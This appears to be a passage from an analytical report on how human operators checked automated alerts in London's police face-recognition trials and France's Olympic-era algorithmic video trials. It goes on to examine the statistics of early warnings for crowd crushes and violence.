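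The software's similarity scores separated true matches from false ones better than the officers did. In Soho and Romford, where Fussey and Murray list the scores, all nine people whom officers wrongly stopped had scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct matches had scored 0.61 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrongful stops but missed two correct matches. That cutoff was chosen with hindsight from a small number of cases, and the scores would probably separate true and false matches less clearly in a new trial.

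### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray conclude that there was a "presumption to intervene", meaning that the way officers worked made a stop likely after an alert even when they doubted the match. This was partly because they had little time to decide. At Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a person would walk past them within seconds of an alert. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description while still comparing the faces, and officers tried to stop the person each time. At one Romford deployment, the policy was to go ahead with the stop when staff in the van disagreed.

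Handheld devices made this worse. The police intended them partly as a second check, but the devices sent alerts to officers in the street and the control room at the same time, and also showed possible matches below the threshold. Street officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, but they often overruled decisions not to.

A second check reduces false stops only if both people have to agree. Suppose each wrongly accepts 25% of false matches, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, 6% of false matches lead to a stop. If either can order a stop alone, 44% do, compared with 25% when only one person checks.

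The presumption also led to some correct stops. In Soho, an age difference was leading officers in the van to think an alert was wrong, but a colleague had already left to stop the man, who was wanted. In Romford, street officers stopped someone whose match the control room had rejected, and the match was correct. The control room could therefore reject true matches as well as accept false ones.

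But the people stopped by mistake suffered the consequences. In Romford, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street after an alert on a handheld device. The control room later judged the alert not credible. In Stratford, a man had already satisfied officers at a separate knife-detection operation when a false match led other officers to question him minutes later.

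Officers' discretion depended on what their managers told them as well as on the images. Briefings emphasised human judgement, but at one briefing an officer described the software as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Several senior officers told the researchers that police culture made it hard to tell uniformed officers how to act in the street.

### Which error rate?

In 2018 Big Brother Watch said that 98% of police face-recognition alerts in Britain were false. Police now report a false-alert rate of 0.0003%. The figures differ mostly because Big Brother Watch divided false alerts by all alerts, while the police divide them by all faces scanned.

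The London trials show how much the choice matters:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong matches among people stopped | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Alerts never confirmed as correct | 34 of 42 (81%) |
| Alerts that officers rejected | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| False alerts among all faces scanned | A small fraction of 1% |

The false-alert rate per face is a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged, but an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. Because so few of the people scanned are on the watchlist, that share can be very high even when the rate per face is tiny.

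The 38% figure is based on the method that Davies, Innes and Dawson of Cardiff University used to evaluate South Wales Police's trials between May 2017 and March 2018. Fussey and Murray explain that the evaluation counted an alert as false if the operator judged it incorrect. This method cannot test the human check because it treats the operator as always right. Applied to London, it would count all 26 accepted alerts as correct, although identity checks confirmed only eight. The Cardiff researchers also found that officers became better at using the system with experience, which fits the rise in rejections in London.

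### The latest figures

The police record has improved greatly since those trials. Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026) reports 12 false alerts in 2025. The force scanned more than 3.5 million faces that year and made 1,010 arrests, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most 1.2% of alerts were false. False alerts were therefore a small share of both faces scanned and alerts issued, and the old 98% figure does not describe the force's present system.

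Other forces' results are harder to interpret. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police told the BBC all 61 of its alerts were correct. Even if 5% of alerts were false in the long run, 61 correct alerts in a row would happen about one time in 23. The British Transport Police's single false alert is even weaker evidence.

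A correct alert can also be an operational false positive. In Romford, the software correctly identified someone on an out-of-date watchlist whom the police no longer wanted. None of these figures include misses.

The human check seems to have contributed little to the improvement. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, the Metropolitan Police wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025; officers spoke briefly to six and did not stop the other four. Even if officers rejected all four of those matches, they caught only 40% of the false matches, compared with at most 53% in the trials. Ten cases are too few to say that officers have become worse, but the large fall in wrongful stops must be mainly because the software produces fewer false alerts. The force now uses a threshold of 0.64, though scores from different versions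 of the software may not be comparable.

Perhaps one alert in 100 is now false, so officers get much less practice at spotting errors than they did in 2019. The remaining false matches may also be harder to spot, as the research on stricter face-recognition settings found.

Eight of the ten people were Black. The force told BBC News that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If 30% of them were Black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more out of ten would be Black about once in 630 times. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18 times. A watchlist with more Black people on it would also give Black passers-by more chances of resembling someone listed.

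In a National Physical Laboratory test, 400 volunteers walked past cameras among crowds. At a threshold of 0.6, all seven false alerts were for people from ethnic minorities, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police now uses a higher threshold, but seven cases at one setting cannot show that raising it removes this disparity.

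### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024, police officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence. Face-recognition software had matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026). Thompson said the experience left him distressed, angry and afraid of being wrongly identified again.

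Brothers often look alike to both software and people, so the assumption that the software and the officers will make independent errors is least plausible for this kind of match. Comparing the same two photographs again might not have helped. The officers needed other evidence of who Thompson was, and they asked him to supply it.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court, arguing that it left officers too much freedom to decide where to use face recognition and whom to look for. On 21 April 2026, the court dismissed the claim, finding that the policy set clear enough limits. Starkey (2026) reported that day in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants were set to appeal.

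The ruling does not settle whether the human check works. It concerned a policy adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson, and the judges said they were not assessing the merits of face recognition as a policing tool. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's equality duty. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

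## What operators did with crowd alerts in the French trials

The Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes took part in the French trials of automated alerts around the 2024 Paris Olympics. The law of 19 May 2023 barred them from using face recognition, and a decree limited the software to eight types of event: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in closed areas, people on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires.

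Crowd safety was one of the main reasons for the experiment. After security problems at the Champions League football final in May 2022, a government report and a Senate inquiry recommended a legal basis for software that counts people and detects crowd movements. When the state invited bids, it required every supplier to offer alerts for crowd movements, crowd density and closed areas, while alerts for abandoned objects, weapons, falls and fires were optional.

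Wintics ranked first among bidders for both the Paris region and public transport, so the police, SNCF and RATP all used its software. Cannes used software from Videtics. The results therefore describe mainly one product, as the Comité d'évaluation acknowledges. By the end of 2024, the services had tested alerts at 33 events, in about 70 places and with some 800 cameras. The contracts had cost about €886,000.

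### How the services set up crowd alerts

Density alerts depend on how well the software counts people, which depends on where the camera is. The police mounted some cameras so high that the software had trouble counting people who stood close together. The software also did worse when a camera was too close to show whole bodies. This is a risk in the metro, where cameras hang no more than 2.7 metres above the floor.

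The common density threshold of five people per square metre was set high to spare operators false alerts. Choosing a sensible threshold also requires watching the place beforehand to learn how full it normally gets.

RATP set a minimum speed for crowd movement alerts. SNCF had been troubled by false alerts about groups calmly walking the same way. A high minimum removes these, but it may also miss a dangerous crowd packed too tightly to move fast.

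The services had little time to find good settings. SNCF began adjusting its cameras almost two weeks before an event, and RATP spent ten days on this before the Olympics. The police at first had less than three days, and Cannes had four. An official from the interior ministry had to supervise the work. At the Roland-Garros tennis tournament, a police operator needed several attempts to find thresholds that produced useful alerts. The police concluded that someone has to adjust the settings during the event, because the right ones depend on what is happening.

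### How settings decided the number of alerts

| Service and period | Density alerts | False density alerts | Crowd-movement alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 0 |
| SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 2 |
| Cannes, film festival | 0 | n/a | 0 |

RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. It had received only one before then, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF detected two crowd movements across all its trials. The Comité d'évaluation attributes the lack of density alerts at Cannes to the high threshold there.

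An absence of alerts could mean that no crowd moved dangerously or that the software missed dangerous movements. The committee's assessment is inconsistent. It lists crowd movements among the events that the software detected satisfactorily, but then says that performance is hard to assess because the services had chosen settings that produced so few alerts. The second statement is better supported, because two crowd-movement alerts at the Paralympics, both classed as correct, provide almost no evidence of how many movements the software would catch.

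SNCF reported 100% precision for its density alerts, based on five alerts that were all correct. Even if 40% of such alerts were false in the long run, five in a row would be correct about one time in 13.

RATP's alert count, 70 times SNCF's, is a poor measure of how much more crowded the metro was. SNCF checked density on only about 50 of its 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region and didn't use the software in stations near the Stade de France, where many officers were already present. With RATP's 30-second delay between repeat alerts, one crowded platform could produce 346 alerts in less than three hours. The number of alerts can therefore be far larger than the number of crowds, and one long queue that the software measures correctly can greatly raise its apparent precision.

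The choice of cameras can also prevent an alert. After Gare de Lyon became overcrowded on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked whether its software should have sent a density alert. None of the cameras set up to measure density had a view that could have shown the problem, so the control room got no alert, and a lower threshold would not have changed that.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

During the 20 days of Olympic operation, RATP's staff classified alerts as correct or false. They also counted the operationally relevant alerts, which were those they passed to the security control post for a further check or possible intervention.

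| Type of alert | Technically correct | False | Share correct | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| All | 1,569 | 516 | 75% | 14 |

Of the software's 2,085 alerts, 1,569 (75%) were technically correct, but only 14 (0.7%) were operationally useful. RATP's staff handled about 104 alerts a day and passed on fewer than one a day.

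Density alerts were correct more often than any other type, but they were the least likely to be useful. Only one in 346 was relevant, compared with about one in 97 alerts for abandoned objects. These rates are based on only two relevant objects and one relevant crowd, so their order could easily change. A more accurate detector would have helped little, because even if the software had made no mistakes about density, RATP would have had 305 density alerts, with only one relevant. To help operators more, the service would have to change what triggers an alert, for example by excluding places where staff are already managing the crowd.

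Retraining or a better camera may reduce the number of wrong alerts, but operational false positives depend on the schedule of events, the number of staff nearby and the service's reason for wanting the alert.

RATP attributed its low figure to the exceptional number of security and crowd-management teams in its stations. Its other results fit that explanation. Staff passed 62 alerts to the control post over the whole experiment, including 14 during the Olympics and seven during the Paralympics. If RATP counted them all in the same way, the other 41 came from shorter trials at concerts and other events, when fewer extra staff were present. That would make the software more useful on an ordinary evening than during the Games, but nobody can calculate the share of alerts passed on without knowing how many the software produced at those events.

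RATP described the 62 cases as operational interventions based directly on alerts. The Comité d'évaluation says that only a few led to interventions, all for abandoned objects or people in closed areas. An alert that leads an operator to ask a colleague for a second opinion has had some effect, but counting it as an intervention is misleading.

The police reported that alerts were much more useful at the Paralympics. They received 431 detections: 401 for density, 21 for movement in the wrong direction, seven for fires and two for crowd movements. Of these, 45 were false, so about 90% were technically correct. The police said that 55, or 13%, had operational value and allowed the command room to take some action. If no false alert was useful, at least 28 of those 55 must have been density alerts, because only 27 correct detections concerned anything else.

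The police's 13% is far above RATP's one in 346, but the two services seem to have counted different things. The committee found that no density or crowd-movement alert required an intervention, and it credited the police software with only one intervention in the whole experiment, for a person in a closed area. The 55 actions may therefore have been lesser steps, such as watching a place more closely. The police used a looser standard for calling an alert useful, so the higher figure is weak evidence that their alerts worked better than RATP's.

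SNCF's figures for abandoned objects show another way to define a useful alert. Of 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false and 102 (38%) were correct, but 81 of the correct ones were for cleaning equipment. SNCF considered an object relevant if it was dangerous in itself or its contents were hidden, as with a suitcase or an opaque rubbish bag. By that standard, 21 of the 270 alerts (8%) were worth checking. Only one abandoned object led to an intervention in all of SNCF's trials, during the Paralympics.

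SNCF's overall figures need some caution, because they cannot all be right if the services' totals cover the same period and use the same definitions. SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct. Given its results for objects and density, fewer than 30 of the false alerts can have been for closed areas. But SNCF counted 233 false closed-area alerts across all its events, and had only 179 closed-area alerts of any kind outside the Olympics, so at least 54 of the false ones must have come from the Olympics.

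### Cannes: too many alerts, then fewer

Cannes first tried the software at its film festival, from 14 to 26 May 2024. The 17 connected cameras produced 37,194 alerts. Municipal police officers handled 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The closed-area and wrong-way alerts worked, but the people detected in closed areas were the festival's own security guards.

One officer was on duty at a time, day and night. On average, two alerts arrived every minute and the officer dealt with one every 44 seconds, while also keeping a log by hand. The officer is unlikely to have checked each one carefully. Almost a third of the alerts, 11,555 in all, went unhandled. This doesn't break a rule that a person must judge every alert before it has consequences, because an unread alert has none. But the person is no longer noticing the few alerts that matter, which was the reason for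 using the software.

The officers called the system unsustainable and discouraging. They also thought the person watching alerts would have been more useful on patrol. The city concluded that the software had brought no real benefit during the festival.

Cannes raised the alert threshold for a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market later that year. It also chose better-placed cameras, worked more closely with Videtics, replaced the handwritten log with an electronic one and gave the officer several screens so they could do other work between alerts. Officers and managers said the reduction in alerts was decisive, and the officers were now satisfied with the system.

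The software still made many mistakes. At the marathon, it confused the right and wrong directions, and the supplier did not fix this before the race ended. Across all the events in Cannes, only one alert led officers to check something in person. After that alert, at the Christmas market's funfair, they found a blunt katana that someone had won as a prize.

Cannes changed so much at once that it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the threshold. A comparison with SNCF suggests that the volume of alerts mattered a great deal. SNCF's operators got about 28 alerts a day, a hundredth of the number at the festival, and needed no extra staff. Fewer than one in 200 alerts led to an intervention, yet five of the six operators who answered an internal survey wanted the trials to continue. When alerts were few, these operators seem to have accepted them even though they rarely mattered.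 However, SNCF's alerts were also correct more often than not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of volume from that of accuracy.

Staff satisfaction is also a poor way to choose the alert threshold, because officers will be pleased to get fewer false alerts even if the software misses more events.

### What operators could not see

RATP and SNCF disagreed about whether an alert should outline what had triggered it. Wintics' software could show this during setup but not in live use. The Comité d'évaluation thought the display might make checking easier and help operators understand mistakes. The Cannes police were closer to SNCF's view and stressed that officers should search actively for human control to be real.

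One SNCF operator said that false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. But SNCF also reported that operators had to examine the image and other cameras to find the reason for an alert, which was not always easy. Operators may find false alerts harder to tolerate when the system doesn't show the cause, even if they reach the right decision.

The law limited an alert to naming the event, so operators had to judge crowd density by eye. Outlining what triggered a density alert might add little, because the whole zone triggered it. Operators would probably learn more from the estimated number of people, the size of the zone and how the count had changed over the last few minutes. Experiments on explanations could test whether these additions improve decisions.

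The committee repeatedly asked services to check samples of video for missed events, but only some did, and only occasionally. SNCF compared its alerts with incidents reported to the command post and found no missed events on the cameras and at the times it had tested. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could only find missed events that someone had noticed and reported.

The Paris police did no such checks on their own initiative. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, their software detected two police patrols in a closed area. The committee noted that the police could easily find out whether other patrols had gone there undetected. When asked, the police checked and found that the software had detected the only two patrols that entered that day. The test was very small, but it took little effort and checked for missed detections, which even thousands of alerts could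 not reveal.

The committee also wanted staff to leave bags, enter closed areas and simulate other events to see whether the software reacted. RATP considered having its employees imitate a crowd movement in a closed station, but decided against it because it was unsure whether the law allowed this. The experiment was legal only for the security of real events. Without such tests, and because real crowd surges are rare, the services had almost no way of finding out whether the crowd-movement alerts worked.

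### Benefits and objections

The Comité d'évaluation judged the software's operational value "limited but real" and found that it worked best for closed areas and wrong-way movement. At Vaires-sur-Marne, police had to cover a large uninhabited area without permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles could reach it quickly, and drones helped operators check alerts. At RATP, the time between an alert and an intervention fell by half.

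The committee was right that interventions are an incomplete measure of value, because an operator who checks a crowd and finds it safe has learned something useful even if nobody is sent. But the committee also doubted that density alerts add much to safety, because dangerous crowding usually occurs where staff are already present and would react without an alert. Gare de Lyon shows that staff may still need help seeing how a problem is developing across a large station, but the software did not provide that help.

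Transport companies thought density alerts could also help them run stations. Crowding can be a sign of broken ticket machines or an obstacle in a corridor, and RATP said that alerts helped it place staff better when crowds left events. SNCF thought the security benefit was minor but expected the alerts to help station managers direct passengers. So some alerts that security operators dismissed might have been useful to someone else. However, the law allowed the software to be used only for safety, not for running stations more smoothly.

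RATP's staff strongly supported the experiment, while police opinion was more divided. One police operator called the software "perhaps the future, not the present". The police had to use three separate interfaces and wanted alerts to make a sound so that an operator would not have to keep watching the alert screen. They also found that handling alerts took one person full time.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, feared that operators would follow the machine's prompts instead of looking for danger themselves. France's national advisory commission on human rights warned that automation bias could lead operators to carry out the machine's decisions instead of controlling it.

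RATP's staff took no further action on more than 99% of Olympic alerts, including 1,555 that were technically correct, so there is little evidence that operators would act on every alert. It is harder to rule out that operators will stop searching for themselves. RATP's alert staff sat in a separate room and the Cannes officer had a separate workstation, so handling alerts took them away from other duties. The number of rejected alerts does not show what they would have noticed elsewhere.

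Critics also objected to the software itself. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme considered it a threat to free movement and expression and worried that it would lead to fewer staff on the ground. According to a 2026 amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, poorly controlled or insufficiently audited algorithms could treat people unequally in public spaces.

### The law after the trials

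The original authorisation expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had added an extension to a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council rejected it on 24 April because it was unrelated to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a submission to the council. Supporters then put an extension in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. When the Assemblée nationale examined that bill, a deputy said that preparations for the 2024 Games had run short of time in two areas, one of them algorithmic video. The resulting law of 20 March 2026 extended the experiment to the end of 2027.

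A broader security law, RIPOST, soon replaced that deadline. The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), passed on 21 July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), article 50 extends the experiment to 2030 and no longer restricts it to events. Services may also use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety.

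Each authorisation can now last three months, up from one month in the original experiment, and can be renewed for as long as the threat continues. La Quadrature du Net argues that this could make the surveillance almost permanent. A ministerial order will list the buildings, which the group expects could be in any French town. It sees the successive extensions as a strategy of small steps that prevents real public debate.

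Longer authorisations would give services more time to adjust cameras and thresholds, which the 2024 trials showed they needed. More of the correct alerts might also be useful with fewer extra officers around. But settings chosen for a stadium crowd may be wrong for an ordinary weekday, and operators could go months without a dangerous crowd to judge them by. Counting missed detections would matter more, but La Quadrature du Net wrote in September 2026 that it was still unclear whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed.

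## Warnings issued before anything has happened

The French density alerts reported that too many people were already standing in one place, but the services wanted the alerts because of what might happen next. "Early warning" can mean detecting an event that has begun, forecasting one from a known precursor, or flagging behaviour as unusual without specifying an event. How much an operator can verify depends on which of these the software is doing.

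On the night of a concert, software monitoring a station concourse might flag a group near the ticket machines because people rarely move that way on that camera. The operator can see that the group is walking against the crowd. But the alert doesn't specify an event, so the operator has nothing further to confirm, and nothing that happens later can prove the alert wrong.

At 22:40, the concourse holds 1,600 people, or four per square metre, and each minute 100 more people enter than leave. If this continues, density will reach six per square metre at 22:48, so the software sends a forecast. The operator can check the count and the flow at the doors, but not whether the flow will continue, because the last concertgoers may have just come in.

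At 22:50, the software detects that people have fallen at the foot of the escalator. An operator can confirm the alert with one look, but it comes too late to prevent the fall.

The messages at 22:35 and 22:40 are anticipatory alerts. Real systems do not always fit into one category. For example, a density alert detects a current state, but five people per square metre matters only because of what it could lead to, so staff who act on the alert are making their own forecast.

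### The case for acting early

Operators who wait to verify a warning may act too late to prevent harm. On 12 January 2006, a crush at the Hajj pilgrimage in Mina, Saudi Arabia, killed more than 340 people near the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen (2007), in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, analysed video of the crowd and concluded that once people are packed so tightly that the crowd moves them against their will, even large numbers of security staff can hardly control it. Before that point, staff can still hold people back, redirect them or divide the crowd into blocks, but these measures take time.

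There is a good argument for acting on an anticipatory alert, but it holds only if the signal predicts harm, the operator can judge the signal in time, a needless response does little damage, and the service records outcomes so that it can correct the alert threshold.

A service can also act early without any alert. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008), another study of the Jamarat Bridge, recommends running pedestrian facilities well below their maximum capacity. For the next Hajj, the Saudi authorities made the streets one-way, scheduled groups of pilgrims, left no room for crowds to gather on the plaza and enlarged the pillars at which pilgrims throw stones. They also started counting people automatically from camera images. More pilgrims came than the year before, and the event passed safely. Because the authorities made all these changes at once, nobody can say how much each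 contributed, but most did not require an operator to judge a warning.

### Signals before a crush

Helbing and colleagues' video covers 45 minutes, during which the crowd's movement changed abruptly twice.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:53 | Flow fell below 0.8 people per second for each metre of width, and stop-and-go waves began |
| 12:19 | The crowd began pushing people in all directions |
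| About 12:29 | People fell and the accident began |

Where local density passed six people per square metre, the flow dropped to a third or less, so fewer people left than arrived and the crowd became still denser. People who stumbled could not get up, and those behind them could not stop. This happened on flat, fairly open ground with no significant flow in the opposite direction, where an operator might not have expected a crush.

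The researchers call the irregular pushing "crowd turbulence" and propose measuring it by what they call pressure:

pressure = density × variance of velocity

Turbulence began when this figure passed 0.02 per second squared, and the accident started when the figure peaked. At eight people per square metre, local velocities need to vary by only about five centimetres per second to reach that threshold.

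Ten minutes' warning from turbulence, or more than 30 from the drop in flow, would be very useful. But the threshold comes from one disaster, and the researchers chose it afterwards. Video from the same place in 2005, when the pressure stayed lower and no accident occurred, showed similar patterns. That fits the theory, but two years are not enough to establish a cutoff, and the cutoff's numerical value also depends on how large an area the software averages over.

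Helbing and colleagues also cite an estimate that turbulent waves occur at dozens of events worldwide each year. Suppose there are 40 such events and people die at two of them. A perfect turbulence detector that warned of imminent deaths would be wrong at 38 of the 40 events, whereas one that warned only that people had lost control of their own movement would be right at all of them.

The same distinction matters in a newer study. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, in four years. More than 5,000 people fill a square of about 50 by 20 metres while they wait for the ceremony. About half an hour before it started, when density reached roughly four people per square metre, the crowd began to sway. Groups of hundreds of people moved together in rough circles, taking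 about 18 seconds per turn, although nobody was directing them. By the start, density averaged close to six people per square metre and reached nine in places. A moving group could weigh more than ten tonnes.

The researchers found the same oscillations in video from the start of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Duisburg, Germany, where a crush killed 21 people. They suggest monitoring crowds for these oscillations, which appear while people are still moving by less than the width of a body. Software can detect them in raw video without tracking anyone.

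San Fermín is also the best argument against treating crowd oscillation as a forecast of disaster. Its crowds are dense but safe, and Physics Today (2025) calls it a happy counterexample to the Love Parade. A system that warned of a crush whenever the crowd oscillated would have been wrong at San Fermín every year. One true alert and four false ones do not give a usable positive predictive value, because Gu and colleagues chose the Love Parade for its disaster and San Fermín for its safety.

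How widely the result applies is also uncertain. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, one reviewer asked whether young, excited festivalgoers might be starting the movement on purpose, and pointed to a 2013 experiment in which up to 600 people stood in a ten-metre square without oscillating. Another doubted that the findings would hold in a typical stadium concert. The Love Parade analysis partly answers these doubts. The rhythm also changes with the space. When security staff at San Fermín split the crowd in two, each half swayed faster. A monitoring system would therefore need to look for different frequencies in different places.

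Gu and colleagues say crowd movement of this kind is periodic, not turbulent, so researchers do not yet agree on what software should measure. More data would help, but *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025), a review, notes that field studies are rare, partly because dense crowds are hard to record. Camera position also matters. The researchers in Pamplona filmed from buildings around the square and had a much better view than the low cameras in the Paris metro provide.

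The evidence that dense crowds can lose control of their movement is therefore good. It is much weaker on how often serious harm follows.

### Signals before violence

Threatening behaviour is even harder for software to detect, because the signs are less specific. The EU's ADABTS project tried to identify these signs. Its *D1.4 Final report* (2013) describes an analysis of about 140 hours of video, in which people tended to run or wave their hands before an incident and to kick, push and hit during it. The researchers also tracked camera operators' eye movements and asked 28 experts to rate possible signs of trouble. Operators rarely raised an alarm because of a single sign, such as nervousness. They looked for combinations of signs, and judged them differently in airports, stadiums and town centres.

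Because fights are rare, even signs that usually precede one can be poor predictors. Suppose the signs come before 80% of fights but also appear in 2% of uneventful five-minute periods, and one period in 10,000 leads to a fight. Only about one alert in 250 would be followed by a fight. The share could be lower at a football ground, where supporters wave and run when their team scores.

CORDIS's *Increasing public safety*, an EU summary of the ADABTS project, says the project will help fight crime, terrorism and rioting by detecting potential threats early. In the final report's evaluation, however, one detector that combined sound and video could tell calm scenes from rowdy ones but struggled with subtler cases, and could only detect open aggression that was already under way.

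Another ADABTS method looked for unusual paths through the stadium's entrance hall, and the paths it ranked as most unusual were the ones the researchers considered anomalous. This is a fair test of finding odd movement, but people had acted out the scenes, so it shows little about whether odd movement predicts harm. The experts who saw demonstrations often expected many false alarms, partly because threatening and normal behaviour can look very similar. They gave aggression detection a relatively low rating and preferred simpler tools, such as tracking people and showing their positions on a map.

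These results are from 2013, and software has since become far better at recognising what people are doing. That should help it detect a punch, but it will help less with predicting one if people who are about to fight behave much like people who aren't.

### Judging a warning in time

Operators may be unable to see even a good signal of danger. Helbing and colleagues think live video is poorly suited to spotting critical conditions, because local density varies so much within a crowd. They noticed the stop-and-go waves only when they played the recording at ten times normal speed.

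An operator might be able to check some forecasts by watching the last ten minutes of footage in one minute, at ten times normal speed. There would be time for this with half an hour's warning, and perhaps even with ten minutes'. The 5-to-10-second clips that some systems send with an alert would be much less useful. One turn of the San Fermín crowd took about 18 seconds, so a ten-second clip would show little more than half of it.

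Early on, when people are moving by less than a body's width, an operator may not see the movement at any playback speed. The operator then has to decide mostly on trust whether to accept the software's measurement, and nobody has yet shown that crowd-warning software is reliable enough to deserve that trust. If operators can't check the warnings and most are followed by nothing, they will probably ignore many of them, as people did in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

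Operators can check a forecast like the one at 22:40 more easily, especially if the alert includes the inflow and outflow. They may also have information that the software lacks, such as that the concert has an encore. An alert that only labels movement as abnormal gives them much less information to assess.

### When is it worth acting?

An operator or manager should act on a warning when

p × H > C

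where p is the probability that the harm will occur if nobody acts, H is the harm that acting would avoid if so, and C is the cost of acting. If the response prevents only half of the harm, H is half of the total.

Suppose closing a gate in the station makes 2,000 people wait outside for ten minutes. If an hour of each person's time is worth $15, the closure costs $5,000. If a crush would do $50 million of harm and the closure would avoid half of it, closing the gate is worthwhile when the chance of a crush is above one in 5,000. Closing the gate in response to a warning can therefore be justified even if 999 in 1,000 such warnings are false.

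That calculation holds only if people can wait safely outside. If closing the gate creates a one-in-10,000 chance of an equally bad crush in the street, the expected cost of closing it doubles to $10,000 and the required probability rises to one in 2,500. In a narrow street, the added risk outside could easily be greater than the risk inside.

Now suppose software forecasts violence at a protest, and the police consider sending 100 more officers for five hours at a cost of $30,000. Violence would do $1 million of harm, and the officers would prevent 30% of it. They should go if the chance of violence is above 10%. But a large police presence can also provoke people. If it causes equally harmful violence at one in five protests that would otherwise have stayed peaceful, the required probability becomes 46%:

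300,000p > 30,000 + 200,000(1 − p)

This still leaves out people who stay away from a lawful protest because of the police, and the effect on officers who arrive expecting violence. Predicting crimes by particular people raises further legal and statistical problems.

A needless response therefore often does little damage when it involves a gate, but often does more when it involves deploying police. Although the amounts used here are made up, the probabilities needed to justify the two responses differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so a service shouldn't use the same threshold for both. It makes more sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence, as in a manual written by Mapo, a district of Seoul, and described in Smart City Korea (2022). At two or three people per square metre, staff watch the cameras more closely. At four or five, the district mobilises an emergency team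 and informs the police and fire services.

### When staff act and nothing happens

If staff respond to an anticipatory alert and no harm follows, either the alert was false or the response worked, and the log looks the same in both cases. Operators can tell that an alert about someone in a closed area was false if they find no one there, but after closing a gate in response to a warning, they cannot see what would have happened if it had stayed open.

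Suppose staff intervene after all of 100 warnings, and dangerous crowding follows two of them. If p is the share of warnings that would have led to dangerous crowding without a response, and e is the share of those cases that the response prevents, then

p × (1 − e) = 2%

This is one equation with two unknowns, and very different answers fit it.

| Share of cases the response prevents | Warnings that were right | False warnings | Cases prevented |
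|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 96 | 2 |
| 90% | 20 | 80 | 18 |
| 98% | 100 | 0 | 98 |

A manager who believes the first row will raise the threshold or switch the system off, while one who believes the last row will try to get more warnings. They cannot settle the disagreement by collecting more logs of the same kind, even after 10,000 warnings.

When operators act on a warning and nothing happens, they may not be able to tell whether the warning was false or their action worked. Someone who closes a gate 50 times and sees the crowd stay calm each time may conclude that the software gives false alarms, although every closure may have been necessary. Another person could become convinced that they have prevented 50 disasters. A service that counts every uneventful response as a false alarm will teach its staff to distrust the software, while counting them all as successes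 will teach staff that every warning was right.

One way to separate the explanations is silent running, in which the software records its warnings without showing them to anyone. Staff manage the crowd as usual, and researchers later check what happened. This estimates p under ordinary crowd management, which isn't quite the p in the equation because experienced staff may notice the same danger and close the gate anyway. Researchers therefore also need a record of what staff did.

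Silent running works best for warnings that would need a high probability to justify a response. In the protest example, about 30 silent forecasts with no violence would make a probability above 10% implausible, which would rule out the deployment even if officers never provoked anyone. For the gate, ruling out a probability above one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 silent warnings without a crush. Few services could collect that many, and none should hide a warning from staff if it might save lives that night. They could instead run the software on recordings, or study a milder and more common outcome, such as density above seven people per square metre. Helbing and colleagues quote the crowd-safety researcher John Fruin as saying that a crowd becomes almost a fluid mass at about that density.

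Operators can measure both how often warnings are right and how well the response works by randomising the response. Suppose that after each of 100 warnings, a computer decides at random whether staff close the gate or only watch. If dangerous crowding follows ten of the 50 warnings where staff only watch and one of the 50 where they close the gate, then about 20% of the warnings were right, and closing the gate prevented about 90% of the cases. If crowding follows only one warning in each group, the warnings were mostly false and closing the gate made no visible difference.

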